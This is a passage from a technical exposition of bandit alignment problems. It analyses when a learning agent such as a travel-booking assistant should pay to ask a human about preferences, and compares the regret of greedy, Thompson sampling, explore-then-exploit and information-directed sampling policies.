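| 3 | 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 | 1/2, 1/2, 3/5, 4/5 | 0.6 | 1/10 |

The second question costs another 1.5 but can't lead to a better decision. If the first answer was "yes", a second "yes" confirms the choice of arm 1, and a "no" brings the estimate back to 1/2, where the two arms are equally good. If the first answer was "no", a "yes" also produces a tie. The second answer still gives the agent about 0.137 nats of information about $\theta_1$, compared with 0.193 for the first (own calculation).

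*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) traces this effect to Radner and Stiglitz, who pointed out in 1984 that information need not have diminishing returns. Information that barely changes a belief may be worthless because it leaves the decision unchanged, while more of it could be valuable. Whitmeyer argues that the effect depends on how one measures the amount of information, and that returns do diminish under a natural measure. The natural unit for the agent here is the question, because it pays for each one separately.

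Asking three questions lowers the total reward by 4.5 and then raises it by 0.1 per step, so it is better than asking none if more than 45 steps remain. It is better than asking just one only if there are more than 193 steps in total, including those spent on questions (own calculation).

The agent can do better by deciding after two answers whether to ask a third question. If the first two answers agree, a third can't change the agent's choice, so it should ask again only if they disagree, which happens one time in three. This plan still gains 0.1 per step but needs only 2⅓ questions on average, so it overtakes asking a single question after 128 steps instead of 193 (own calculation).

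If the agent knew $\theta_1$ exactly, it would gain 1/8 per step. With an odd number of questions $n$, it gains $(n+1)/(8(n+2))$, which gets closer to 1/8 as $n$ grows but never reaches it. Over $T$ steps, the best number to fix in advance is the one that maximises $(T-n)(n+1)/(8(n+2)) - 1.5n$ (own calculation):

| Total steps $T$ | Best number of questions | Share of steps spent asking |
|---|---|---|
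| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 275 | 0.03% |

The number of questions worth asking grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, so questions should take up a smaller share of the steps in a longer deployment.

### Many arms and uncertain outcomes

With more arms, a second question about the same arm can become useful. Suppose ten arms are all known to have $\phi_a = 1$, and the agent has ten questions. If it asks once about each arm, it almost certainly gets at least one "yes" and can expect 2/3 per step. If it asks twice about each of five arms and ignores the others, it has an 87% chance that at least one arm gets two "yes" answers, which give that arm a posterior mean of 3/4. Overall, it can then expect 0.717 per step (own calculation). *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, by Frazier and Powell, describes the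 same pattern in the general problem of finding the best of several options. When many options look identical, ignoring some completely is often better than dividing the measurements equally.

In the full problem the agent doesn't know $\phi_a$ either, and this affects when it should ask. Suppose it has asked no questions yet, so it expects 0.5 from every arm. One answer about arm $a$ then raises its expected reward by $|2\hat\phi_a - 1|/12$ per step, counting only what it knows at that point about the outcomes (own calculation):

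- If it has never tried the arm, $\hat\phi_a = 1/2$ and the gain is zero.
- After one try, $\hat\phi_a$ is 1/3 or 2/3. The gain is 1/36, and the question pays for itself if more than 54 steps remain.
- After ten tries with the same outcome each time, $\hat\phi_a$ is 1/12 or 11/12. The gain is 5/72, and about 22 steps are enough.

It therefore makes sense to act before asking. Until the first answer, the agent expects the same reward from every arm, so by its own estimate it loses nothing by trying them out. It can then ask about the arms with the most predictable outcomes, including those whose outcome almost never occurs. These figures understate the value of asking early, because an answer becomes more useful as the agent learns more about the arm's outcomes.

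### Why there is no simple exact solution

These calculations cover only a few simple plans. To find the best policy, the agent would have to consider every possible sequence of bookings, questions and results. Krueger and colleagues found that computing the long-term value of a paid observation was intractable even in their simpler bandit, so they used heuristics.

Gittins indices, which solve the classic bandit by rating each arm separately, don't apply here. Jeon and Van Roy state that the conditions for computing them tractably aren't met. According to *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025), the solution requires each arm to be an independent process that changes only when the agent selects it and allows only one action when selected. The agent must also either discount later rewards or eventually stop.

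If each arm and its query count as separate options, they aren't independent, because an answer changes the arm's expected reward. Grouping them into one option restores independence, but then the agent can advance it by either acting or asking. Scully and Terenin show that this prevents the agent from rating each option separately, because the better action may depend on the alternatives. If an option worth selecting has only one possible action, the agent should still select it and take that action when the alternatives get worse.

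The two-arm example shows this over 50 steps (own calculation). If arm 2 gives a reward of 0.5, the agent should ask about arm 1, because one question gains 49/12 − 1.5, or about 2.6. If arm 2 instead gives 0.2 and arm 1 is unchanged, the agent should take arm 1 without asking. It would prefer arm 2 only if $\theta_1$ were below 0.2, so even knowing $\theta_1$ exactly would add only 0.02 per step, or 1 in total, which is less than the 1.5 lost by asking one question.

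Scully and Terenin discuss a similar difficulty in Pandora's box, a problem in which an agent pays to open boxes and keeps the contents of one. If the agent must open a box before taking it, Gittins indices give the best policy. If it may also take a box unopened, finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no one knows an efficient exact method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Good approximations exist, and most of them still use Gittins indices. The bandit alignment problem also lets the agent choose between inspecting an option and taking it, though this doesn't prove that it is equally hard.

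The objective is another obstacle, because Jeon and Van Roy count all steps equally and the problem never ends. They also want methods that could extend to neural networks, so they don't pursue an exact solution.

### What the instance simplifies

In the earlier example with two kinds of traveller, a single truthful answer removed all uncertainty about preferences. Here some uncertainty always remains, because each $\phi_a$ and $\theta_a$ can take any value between 0 and 1. Identifying one exactly would require infinite information, and each observation provides only a finite amount. Jeon and Van Roy consider this property crucial. They find it "preposterous" to assume that a superintelligent system could finish exploring the world, and a model that allowed it would obscure the risk of stopping too early.

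For convenience, the example attaches preferences to single arms and makes them independent, so the agent learns nothing about one arm from an answer about another. A traveller who dislikes landing at six in the morning probably also dislikes landing at seven, but the assistant would have to ask about each flight separately. With a thousand flights, it would have to learn a thousand unrelated preferences, unless the modeller linked them in the prior.

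The reward function is the least realistic part, and Jeon and Van Roy do not claim it is reasonable outside this problem. It treats avoiding an unwanted outcome the same as achieving a wanted one. An action that never causes a disaster the human dreads earns the maximum reward of 1, even if it accomplishes nothing and no other action would have caused the disaster either. The function also does not separately measure how much an outcome matters. If a traveller says "yes" to a hot meal and to a night at the airport equally often, both have the same $\theta_a$, although the meal is a minor matter and the night at the airport ruins the trip.

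## Policies that fail, and how the failure shows

Computing the best policy is impractical, so the agent needs a simpler rule. The obvious candidates come from ordinary bandits, but here they all have linear regret, written $\Omega(T)$, which means that regret grows at least in proportion to $T$. Jeon and Van Roy sketch the reasoning for most of these results but do not fully prove them.

### Asking on a fixed schedule

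Suppose the travel assistant asks one question every hundred steps to stay in touch with what the traveller wants. Lemma 1 in Jeon and Van Roy's paper covers this policy and any other that keeps asking at a steady rate. If the agent has a probability of at least $\delta$ of asking a question in every block of $\tau$ steps, its regret is at least $\delta T/\tau$. The proof is short (own derivation):

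1. If $\tau$ divides $T$, there are $T/\tau$ blocks. The expected number of queries in each is at least $\delta$, so the expected total is at least $\delta T/\tau$.
2. Each query adds $r^* + 1$ to the regret. Mean rewards are never negative, so this is at least 1.
3. An environment action adds $r^* - r_a$ on average, which is never negative, so good bookings can't make up for the queries.

If $\tau$ doesn't divide $T$, the incomplete last block lowers the bound by less than $\delta$. Jeon and Van Roy define blocks that share their endpoints, so one query could count towards two blocks. That could halve the number of queries, but the regret would still be linear.

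With 16 arms, the best arm has a mean reward of about 0.804 on average, so each scheduled question adds about 1.804 to the total loss. Over a million steps, even if every booking is perfect, asking every hundred steps adds 18,040 and asking every 10,000 steps adds only 180 (own calculation). The lemma shows that the average loss never vanishes, but it may be too small to matter in practice.

The remedy is to query less often over time. Krueger and colleagues tested a policy that queries with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. Over a million steps, it would make about 14 queries, fewer than one per arm if there are 16 arms (own calculation). Lemma 1 does not apply, but the policy learns very slowly. In their simulations, it sometimes did badly because it ignored the penalty for each query.

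### A minimum probability for every action

Epsilon-greedy gives every action a fixed minimum probability, and Lemma 2 states that any policy with such a minimum has linear regret. Jeon and Van Roy attribute this to repeatedly choosing arms already known to be poor, but the result also follows from the queries alone. If each of the $N$ queries has probability at least $\epsilon$ at every step, the agent asks with probability at least $N\epsilon$ per step. Lemma 1 with blocks of one step then gives a regret of at least $N\epsilon T$ (own derivation).

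Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent with 16 arms explores on 10% of its steps. Half of these exploratory steps are queries, which lose 1.804 each on average, and the other half are random bookings, which lose 0.304. Even after the agent has learned which arm is best, it loses about 0.105 per step, or about 105,000 over a million steps (own calculation).

A decaying exploration rate avoids this. Russo and colleagues found that the schedule $\epsilon = k/(k+t)$ did better than fixed rates in a bandit with 100 actions and an underlying neural network. In the 16-arm problem with $k = 100$, the agent would explore on about 920 of the first million steps and lose about 970 on them (own calculation). This excludes any losses from its greedy choices while it is still learning.

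In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) set the exploration rate using counts of how often the agent has tried each action. The agent explores whenever the count for its least-tried action falls below a fixed multiple of $\ln t$, so it never stops exploring but does so less and less often. They prove that their method converges to an optimal policy in problems where the agent can see its reward only some of the time.

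### Exploring first and exploiting afterwards

An explore-then-exploit agent gathers information for $\tau$ steps and then always takes the action with the highest expected reward. In the first phase, Jeon and Van Roy's version picks the action whose next observation gives the most information about $\phi$ and $\theta$. This is nearly always one of the least-tried actions, so the agent divides its time almost equally among the $N$ arms and $N$ queries. Jeon and Van Roy compare this policy to A/B testing, in which a company tries two versions of a product for a while and then keeps the one that did better.

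Jeon and Van Roy simulated two lengths for this phase, one of which was $\tau = 3{,}200$. At that length, with 16 arms, the agent takes each of the 32 actions about 100 times. It loses about 3,370 in this phase, mostly on questions (own calculation). With ten times as many arms, it would need ten times as many steps to learn as much about each one.

Theorem 3 shows that the regret is $\Omega(|\mathcal{A}| + T)$, where $|\mathcal{A}| = 2N$ is the total number of actions. The first term arises because the agent must explore every action. The second arises because any finite amount of exploration leaves some chance that the agent will choose the wrong arm and lose reward at every later step.

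The two-arm example from the worked instance, where only $\theta_1$ is unknown, gives exact figures. An agent that stops after an odd number $n$ of answers gains less than the 1/8 per step that full knowledge would bring. The shortfall is $1/(8(n+2))$ at every later step, and each question adds 1.625 to the regret (own calculation):

| Questions $n$ | Loss per step afterwards | Regret after 10,000 steps | After 1 million | After 100 million |
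|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/72 | 150 | 13,900 | 1,389,000 |
| 25 | 1/216 | 87 | 4,670 | 463,000 |
| 275 | 1/2,216 | 451 | 898 | 45,600 |

All three regret curves eventually become straight lines, though this may take a long time to show. With 275 questions, regret only doubles between 10,000 and a million steps, whereas $\sqrt{T}$ grows tenfold, so the policy would look excellent if the experiment stopped there. Between a million and 100 million steps, its regret grows 51-fold.

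The linear term in Theorem 3 depends on $\tau$ staying fixed while $T$ grows. If the designer knows the horizon $T$ and explores longer when $T$ is larger, the argument no longer applies and regret can be sublinear. The theorem is therefore an objection to a fixed exploration budget followed by open-ended deployment, but not to every two-phase policy.

Further bookings can't correct a wrong estimate of $\theta_a$, whereas an agent in an ordinary bandit may notice from its rewards that it is exploiting the wrong arm. Suppose an arm produces its outcome 90% of the time, and the agent estimates $\theta_a$ as 0.6 when it is really 0.4. With more experience, the agent becomes surer of the 90% and more confident in the wrong choice. Its expected reward for the arm approaches 0.58, but the true mean reward is 0.42 (own calculation).

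### Policies that never ask

Because a query is never the best action, neither a reward-greedy agent nor Thompson sampling ever asks.

An upper confidence bound policy never queries, because the agent knows that a query earns exactly −1, so the query's upper bound is also −1, and every arm has a higher one. Giving queries the usual bonus for rarely tried actions would make the policy ask questions, but that bonus is meant to reflect uncertainty about an action's reward, and the query's reward is already known.

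Under the flat prior, any policy that never queries has an expected reward of exactly 1/2 at every step. The proof has three steps (own derivation):

1. Without queries, the history contains only actions and outcomes. The outcomes depend on $\phi$, which is independent of $\theta$, so the history gives no information about $\theta$.
2. The policy chooses its action from the history, so whichever arm $a$ it takes, $\theta_a$ still has its prior mean of 1/2.
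3. The expected reward is therefore $\phi_a \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-\phi_a)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$, whatever $\phi_a$ is.

An agent that never asks would do no better than one that booked flights at random, even if it knew every outcome probability exactly. This result depends on the prior. If the human wanted each outcome with a mean probability of 0.7, an agent with 16 arms could learn which outcome is most likely and earn up to 0.676 without asking (own calculation).

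To find the regret, we also need the average mean reward of the best arm (own calculation). Write $r_a = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}X_a$, where $X_a = (2\phi_a - 1)(2\theta_a - 1)$. Each bracket is uniform between −1 and 1, so the size of $X_a$ is distributed like the product of two uniform numbers between 0 and 1. It is at most $x$ with probability $G(x) = x(1-\ln x)$. Since $X_a$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, for $x$ between 0 and 1

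$$P(X_a \le x) = \frac{1+G(x)}{2}, \qquad P(X_a \le -x) = \frac{1-G(x)}{2}.$$

The largest of $N$ independent values is at most $x$ only if all of them are, so its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a X_a\big] = \int_0^1 \left[1 - \left(\frac{1+G(x)}{2}\right)^{N} - \left(\frac{1-G(x)}{2}\right)^{N}\right] dx.$$

For two arms, the integrand simplifies to $(1-G(x)^2)/2$. The integral of $G(x)^2$ is 17/27, so the mean is 5/27. An agent that never asks loses half of that per step, which is 5/54 or about 0.093. With four arms, it loses 0.170 per step. For 16 arms, numerical integration gives a mean of about 0.609. The best arm then averages about 0.804, and the agent loses about 0.304 per step, or 304,000 over a million steps. The loss per step grows with the number of arms and approaches 1/2.

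Epsilon-greedy, usually the cruder policy, therefore beats Thompson sampling here in the long run. It loses 0.105 per step, about a third of Thompson sampling's 0.304, because it sometimes asks a question at random.

A short trial can make never asking the human look better than it is. The explore-then-exploit agent with $\tau = 3{,}200$ loses about 3,370 while exploring, and Thompson sampling, which never asks, takes about 11,000 steps to lose that much (own calculation). A trial of 5,000 steps would therefore favour Thompson sampling, even though it learns nothing about what the human wants.

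### How the arms get chosen without answers

Theorem 5 states that Thompson sampling has linear regret, which follows from the 1/2-a-step result. Jeon and Van Roy derive it from Lemma 4, which states that Thompson sampling chooses uniformly among the environment actions at every step. The lemma holds at the first step, when all arms look alike. After that, it holds for two arms whatever the history, but it doesn't hold exactly for three or more.

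Suppose the agent has three arms and knows that $\phi = (0.5, 1, 1)$. Arm 1's mean reward is then 0.5, and the other two have mean rewards $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$, both uniform between 0 and 1. Arm 1 is best only if both are below 0.5, which has probability 1/4. The other two arms are equally likely to be best, so Thompson sampling chooses the three arms with probabilities 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8 (own calculation). After enough bookings, the agent's beliefs can come arbitrarily close to this case, so the lemma also fails for some finite histories. The theorem still holds because every arm has an expected reward of 1/2, however the agent divides its choices among them.

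An upper confidence bound policy chooses differently but no better. Arm $a$ can have a mean reward of at most $\phi_a$ if the human always wants the outcome and $1-\phi_a$ if the human never wants it. As the agent learns $\phi$, its bound for each arm approaches the larger of the two. In the worked instance, the bounds approach 0.9 for the flight with the hot meal, 0.6 for the one that lands early and 0.9 for the one that is occasionally stuck overnight (own calculation). The first and last flights get the same bound, though one is the best of the three and the other the worst. The policy favours predictable outcomes and never learns whether the traveller wants them.

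Parisi and colleagues illustrate the same trap with a corridor that has a small coin near the agent and a large one at the far end. The agent sees a coin's value only if it first pushes a button, which incurs a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes both coins are valuable and collects the nearer one without pushing the button. It sees nothing that would lower its estimate, so it keeps collecting the small coin.

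*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) deals with a related setting, in which the agent may never be able to observe some rewards. An optimistic agent would never lower its estimates of these rewards, so the paper's algorithm uses pessimistic estimates for unobserved rewards and adds a separate exploration routine to look for them. Pessimism alone would not help in a bandit alignment problem, since it gives the agent no reason to ask about human preferences either. The exploration routine would have to include questions to the human.

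### Poor actions that reveal the best one

The weakness of Thompson sampling was known before bandit alignment problems were introduced. Russo and Van Roy demonstrated it with a problem that has $K$ ordinary actions, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0. An extra action, numbered 0, gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ here is the number of the best action. That reward is never more than 1/2, so action 0 is never the best choice, but taking it once reveals $\theta$.

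Thompson sampling never chooses action 0 and tries the others one at a time. With 1,000 ordinary actions, it makes 499.5 wrong choices on average, each losing 1. An agent that starts with action 0 loses less than 1 in total (own calculation).

Their other examples are less contrived. In one, a shop repeatedly shows a selection of $m$ products to a customer of unknown type. The best selection for a known type contains only products for that type, so Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound policies only ever show selections aimed at a single type. A mixed selection would let the shop learn about $m$ times as fast. In another example, exactly one of $d$ components matters. Testing half the remaining components at a time finds it in $\log_2 d$ steps, or 10 steps for 1,024 components. Thompson sampling tests them one by one and may need about a thousand steps.

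In these examples, Thompson sampling is slow but eventually finds the best action, because every failure rules something out. Its total regret is larger when there are more actions, but stops growing once it finds the best one. In a bandit alignment problem, bookings don't rule out any of the human's possible preferences, so regret grows for as long as the agent runs.

Russo and colleagues say Thompson sampling suits problems where the best way to find the optimal action is to test the most promising ones. A bandit alignment problem doesn't meet that condition, because only queries give information about $\theta$. If the traveller left an honest review after every flight, each booking would also give information about $\theta$, and the argument for the 1/2-a-step result would no longer hold.

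### Asking only when one answer would help

A natural fix is to also value each action for how much it is expected to improve the next decision. The knowledge-gradient policy does this by multiplying the expected gain from one more observation by the number of steps left, then adding the action's expected reward.

In the two-arm example with a million steps, the knowledge-gradient agent asks one question and then stops, because a second answer on its own can't improve the decision. It loses 1/24 per step, or about 41,700 in total, while an agent that asks 275 questions has a regret of 898 (own calculation). Russo and Van Roy give an ordinary bandit in which the knowledge gradient never tries the uncertain arm, because a single success can't make that arm look better than the known alternative. Krueger and colleagues reject greedy estimates of a query's value in their own problem for the same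 reason.

With their alternative, the mind-changing cost heuristic, the agent looks further ahead. It estimates how many queries in a row would bring the second-best arm level with the best, and multiplies that number by the reward deducted for each query. The agent queries only if the result is less than a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing to the arm that currently looks best for the rest of the run. In a simulation with six arms and 10,000 steps, the heuristic had slightly lower average regret than a stopping time fixed in advance, and its results depended much less on the designer's settings.

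*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) adds a simpler rule to Thompson sampling, in a bandit where the agent also sees its reward. The agent requests a comparison between two actions only if the two highest expected rewards are close. Under the flat prior here, all arms start with the same expected reward, so the rule would at least make the agent ask. But with a fixed threshold, the agent could stop asking too soon. In the two-arm example, a single "no" lowers the estimate for arm 1 to 1/3, against 1/2 for arm 2. If the threshold is 0.1, the agent stops asking, though there is still a 25% chance that arm 1 is better (own calculation). The threshold would have to shrink as the remaining run gets longer.

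### Telling the failures apart

In a simulation, the modeller knows $\phi$ and $\theta$ and can plot the regret. On a log-log plot, linear regret eventually has a slope of 1 and $\sqrt{T}$ regret a slope of 1/2, but the slope can stay well below 1/2 for a long time first, as it does for the 275-question agent. In real use nobody knows $\theta$, so nobody can plot the regret. The log still records how frequently the agent asks questions, and one can often identify the fault from that.

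| Symptom | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The log contains no questions, and regret rises in a straight line from the first step | The policy takes only actions that might be the best one (greedy choice, Thompson sampling, upper confidence bounds) | Give actions credit for information, as information-directed sampling does |
| The agent asks once or twice and then stops, with most of the run still ahead | It values only the immediate effect of one answer, or a fixed threshold tells it to stop | Estimate the value of several answers together, and take the remaining steps into account |
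| Regret rises steeply, bends at a set step, and then follows a shallower straight line | The exploration phase has a fixed length | Keep exploring at a falling rate, or lengthen the phase with the horizon |
| Questions continue at a constant rate, and regret climbs like a staircase | The agent asks on a fixed schedule | Widen the gaps between questions |
| Questions and bookings of plainly inferior arms both continue at a constant rate | Every action has a fixed minimum probability | Let that minimum shrink towards zero, slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring |

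## Choosing actions by regret and information together

Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014, avoids the failures of the simpler policies by weighing loss against information at every step.

Jeon and Van Roy apply it to the bandit alignment problem. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It updates its posterior for $\phi$ and $\theta$ with the last outcome or answer.
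2. For each action $a$, it estimates the expected shortfall $\Delta_a$, which is the expected reward of the best arm minus the expected reward of $a$.
3. For each action, it computes the information gain $g_a$, which is the mutual information between the next observation and the unknown parameters $\theta$ and $\phi$.
4. It finds the action probabilities $\pi(a)$ that minimise the information ratio
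$$\Gamma(\pi) = \frac{\left(\sum_a \pi(a)\,\Delta_a\right)^2}{\sum_a \pi(a)\,g_a}.$$
5. It draws an action with those probabilities.

In the beta-Bernoulli problem, the agent can compute the information gain from the counts. The shortfall is harder to compute because the agent doesn't know which arm is best. To estimate it, the agent can draw many sets of values for $\phi$ and $\theta$ from its posterior, find the highest mean reward in each set, and average the results. Russo and Van Roy give a version of the algorithm that uses such samples.

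### Why two actions are enough

With 16 arms there are 32 actions, so step 4 involves choosing 32 probabilities. Russo and Van Roy prove that the ratio is a convex function of these probabilities and that some minimising policy uses at most two actions, which makes the search easy.

Both facts have short explanations (own derivation). Write $x$ for the expected shortfall of a mix of actions and $y$ for its expected information. For any number $c$, the square $(x-cy)^2$ is at least zero, so

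$$\frac{x^2}{y} \ge 2cx - c^2y,$$

with equality when $c = x/y$. The ratio is therefore the highest of a family of flat planes, which makes it convex in $x$ and $y$. Since $x$ and $y$ are weighted averages, it is also convex in the probabilities. A convex function has no false minima, so the agent can improve the probabilities step by step without getting stuck.

The best mix needs at most two actions. If each action is a point with its shortfall on the horizontal axis and its information on the vertical axis, the possible mixes fill the polygon around these points. Moving left from any point inside the polygon lowers the shortfall and leaves the information unchanged, so the best mix lies on an edge. Every point on an edge is a mix of the two actions at its ends, so the agent can check all 496 pairs and keep the best.

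For a pair in which action 2 has both the larger shortfall and the larger information gain, setting the derivative to zero gives the probability of action 2 (own derivation):

$$q = \frac{\Delta_1}{\Delta_2-\Delta_1} - \frac{2g_1}{g_2-g_1}.$$

The agent takes only action 1 if the result is negative and only action 2 if it is above 1. The formula also keeps $q(\Delta_2-\Delta_1)$ at or below $\Delta_1$, so the mix loses at most twice as much, on average, as action 1 alone. An agent that already has a good arm therefore gives up little reward to ask questions.

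The randomness is necessary, as a two-armed problem from Russo and Van Roy shows. One arm is known to give a reward half the time. The other gives a reward either three quarters or one quarter of the time, but which is unknown. Suppose a policy always chooses the same arm for a given belief about the uncertain arm. If it chooses the known arm at some belief, the reward reveals nothing about the other arm, so the belief stays the same and the policy chooses the known arm forever. If it chooses the uncertain arm at every belief, it does so even when that arm is almost certainly worse. In both cases, the policy has linear regret under some prior.

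### The first steps with 16 arms

At the start, any single arm pull or query gives 0.193 nats of information. The expected shortfall is about 0.304 for an arm and 1.804 for a query, so the information ratio is about 0.48 for an arm and 16.9 for a query (own calculation). The agent pulls an arm because its ratio is lower.

A second pull of the same arm would give only 0.137 nats, and without answers every arm still has the same expected reward. The agent therefore tries each arm once before repeating any. In the third round, it starts with the arms that have given one success and one failure, because another pull of such an arm gives 0.110 nats, compared with 0.104 for an arm with two matching outcomes (own calculation).

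The agent begins to ask when the formula for $q$ becomes positive. This happens when

$$\frac{g_{\text{query}}}{g_{\text{arm}}} > 1 + \frac{2(\Delta_{\text{query}}-\Delta_{\text{arm}})}{\Delta_{\text{arm}}} = 1 + \frac{2 \times 1.5}{0.304} \approx 10.9.$$

A query must therefore carry about 11 times as much information as a pull. The table shows how the balance shifts for as long as the agent has asked nothing, if each arm's successes and failures are evenly split (own calculation):

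| Pulls of each arm | Information from one more pull (nats) | Query's information relative to a pull | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 26 | 0.0175 | 11.0 | 0.3% |
| 28 | 0.0164 | 11.8 | 1.8% |
| 50 | 0.0095 | 20.3 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 39.6 | 15% |

The agent therefore starts asking questions after roughly 26 to 28 pulls of each arm, or about 420 to 450 steps. An arm that always gives the same outcome falls below the threshold sooner, after about 22 pulls, because its outcomes are less informative. The timing also depends on the shortfall, whose value of 0.304 is an average over the prior. If the arms in a particular problem are unusually predictable, the best one is probably better than average, so the shortfall is larger and the agent asks sooner.

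Suppose the agent has pulled one arm 28 times and seen the outcome 26 times, so that $\hat\phi_a = 0.9$. It asks about this arm and the human says "yes". The arm's expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.633, and its shortfall drops to about 0.18. To be worth asking, another question would have to provide about 19 times as much information as a pull of this arm, but it would provide only about 12 times as much. The agent stops asking and pulls this arm about 18 times before questions become possible again. If the human had said "no", the arm would have looked worse than the others, and the agent would have continued much as before (own calculation).

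### What the delay costs

Studying the environment before asking is sensible, but this agent does it for too long. Waiting from the tenth to the 26th pull of each arm takes 256 steps. If an arm has given the same outcome ten times in a row, one answer about it is worth 5/72 per step, as the worked instance showed. That adds up to about 18 over the 256 steps, while asking gives up only 1.5 (own calculation).

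In a run of 300 steps, the agent would normally never ask, so it would do no better than picking arms at random. Information-directed sampling does not take the number of remaining steps as an input. Russo and Van Roy believe one could design variants that explore less as the end approaches, but here the agent would also have to ask earlier when the run is short.

Hirling and colleagues add a parameter that changes the weight of information. Leaving aside their adjustment for discounted rewards, their agent minimises $\Delta^p/g^{\,p-1}$, where $p = 2$ gives the usual ratio and $p = 1$ gives a greedy agent. In the 16-arm problem, the exponent determines when questions begin (own calculation):

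| Exponent $p$ | Information a query needs, relative to a pull | Pulls of each arm before asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No amount is enough | Never asks |
| 1.25 | 25.6 times | About 64 |
| 2 | 10.9 times | About 26 |
| 3 | 8.4 times | About 20 |
| Very large | 5.9 times | About 13 |

A larger exponent shortens the delay, but even with an extreme one the agent goes more than 200 steps without asking a question. This is partly because the agent's measure of information gives a nat about an outcome probability the same value as a nat about a preference.

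### What the agent should be learning about

The original algorithm uses a different measure. Russo and Van Roy count only information about which action is best, so that the agent doesn't pay for irrelevant facts. Jeon and Van Roy count information about all of $\theta$ and $\phi$. In the bandit alignment problem, the narrower measure fails at the very first step, because no single observation gives any information about which arm is best (own derivation):

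1. Before any answer, $\theta_a$ is as likely to be a given distance above 1/2 as below it. The distribution of $r_a$ therefore depends on how far $\phi_a$ is from 1/2, but not on which side.
2. After one outcome of 1, the density of $\phi_a$ is $2\phi_a$. The densities at $\phi_a$ and at its mirror image $1-\phi_a$ add up to 2, as they did before the pull. The outcome makes one side more likely but gives no information about the distance from 1/2.
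3. The distribution of $r_a$ is unchanged, and the other arms are independent of this one. Each of the 16 arms is still the best with probability 1/16.

The same argument applies to a first answer, with $\theta_a$ and $\phi_a$ exchanged. The denominator of the original ratio is therefore zero for every action. Russo and Van Roy take zero information gain to mean that the agent already knows the best action, which is true in their setting but not here.

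Making the first pull at random does not solve the problem. Once the agent has tried one arm, further observations of that arm give information about which arm is best, but the first observation of any other arm still gives none. If the tried arm has an expected reward of at least 1/2, an untried arm offers no information and no smaller shortfall, so the agent has no reason to try it. The agent may then keep pulling a suboptimal arm forever, which makes its regret linear (own derivation). Counting information about $\theta$ and $\phi$ avoids this, because the first observation of an untried arm then gives 0.193 nats of information.

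The drawback is that the agent also gives up reward to learn facts that don't affect any decision. Russo and Van Roy illustrate this with a shop that can display as many products as it likes. A customer picks a favourite from the display, so the best policy is always to show everything. If the shop maximises reward plus a large enough multiple of the information about the customer's full ranking, it shows everything once and learns the favourite. Then it removes the favourite to learn the second choice, which halves its reward, and continues down the ranking.

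In the two-arm worked instance, arm 2's mean reward doesn't depend on what the human wants, so a question about $\theta_2$ is useless. Yet a first question about either $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$ yields 0.193 nats of information. After the agent has asked about $\theta_1$, a second question about it yields only 0.137 nats, so if the agent asks again, it asks about $\theta_2$ (own calculation).

The same happens with 16 arms. All queries have the same shortfall, so the agent always chooses the most informative one, which is nearly always about one of the arms it has asked about least. The agent therefore spreads its questions almost evenly, including over arms with unpredictable outcomes and arms it has already found to be poor (own derivation). Its expected rewards influence how often it asks, but not which arms it asks about. A person answering 160 questions would get about ten on each arm,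 though by then only a few arms might still be candidates for the best.

A better measure would ignore irrelevant preferences but still assign value to a first observation. Information about the mean rewards $r_a$ would not work, because a first observation leaves their distribution unchanged too.

### The 2024 experiment

Jeon and Van Roy tested information-directed sampling in simulation with 16 arms, averaging the regret over ten problems drawn at random from the prior. They compared it with two explore-then-exploit agents. One explored for 3,200 steps, or about 100 tries of each action, and the other for 16,000 steps, or about 500 tries of each.

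Exploration loses about 1.05 per step on average, or about 16,900 over the longer phase (own calculation). The information-directed agent loses about 0.304 per step until its first question, or about 140 in total if it asks after pulling each arm 29 times.

The regret of both explore-then-exploit agents rose linearly during exploration and became linear again afterwards. Even 500 tries of each action were not enough to identify the best arm in a significant number of problems. On a log-log plot, the information-directed agent's regret approached a slope of 1/2, which corresponds to $\sqrt{T}$ growth. This is slower growth than the upper bound the theorem guarantees.

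Ten problems are a small sample, because regret varies widely from run to run. In Russo and Van Roy's simulations of an ordinary bandit with ten arms and 1,000 steps, information-directed sampling had a mean regret of 18.0, but its regret was below 3.6 in the best tenth of runs and above 35.6 in the worst tenth. Rare failures matter most for long-run regret, and a failure that occurs in one problem in ten has a 35% chance of not appearing in a sample of ten (own calculation).

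The choice of comparison agents also favours information-directed sampling. Jeon and Van Roy included two agents with fixed exploration lengths, but none that chooses its exploration length to suit the horizon. Suppose the loss per step after $\tau$ exploratory steps is $k/\tau$ for some constant $k$, which is roughly how it falls in the two-arm example. The total regret is then about $1.05\tau + kT/\tau$, which is lowest when $\tau$ is proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. At that length, the regret also grows like $\sqrt{T}$ (own calculation). The experiment shows that information-directed sampling beats two fixed schedules without using the horizon, but it might not beat a well-tuned schedule when the horizon is known.

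Evidence from ordinary bandits is stronger. In the same ten-arm simulations, Thompson sampling had a mean regret of 28.1 and the knowledge-gradient policy had 51.0. A version of the knowledge gradient that considers several observations at once and is given the horizon came close, with 18.4. But those simulations had no human queries, so they don't test when the agent should ask.

### Replacing counts with neural networks

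A language model has no simple counts to update, and computing an exact posterior over its parameters is infeasible. Jeon and Van Roy point to approximate methods such as the epinet, which estimates the uncertainty in a neural network's predictions. They argue that these methods make information-directed sampling practical for large networks, but their experiment uses only the small problem.

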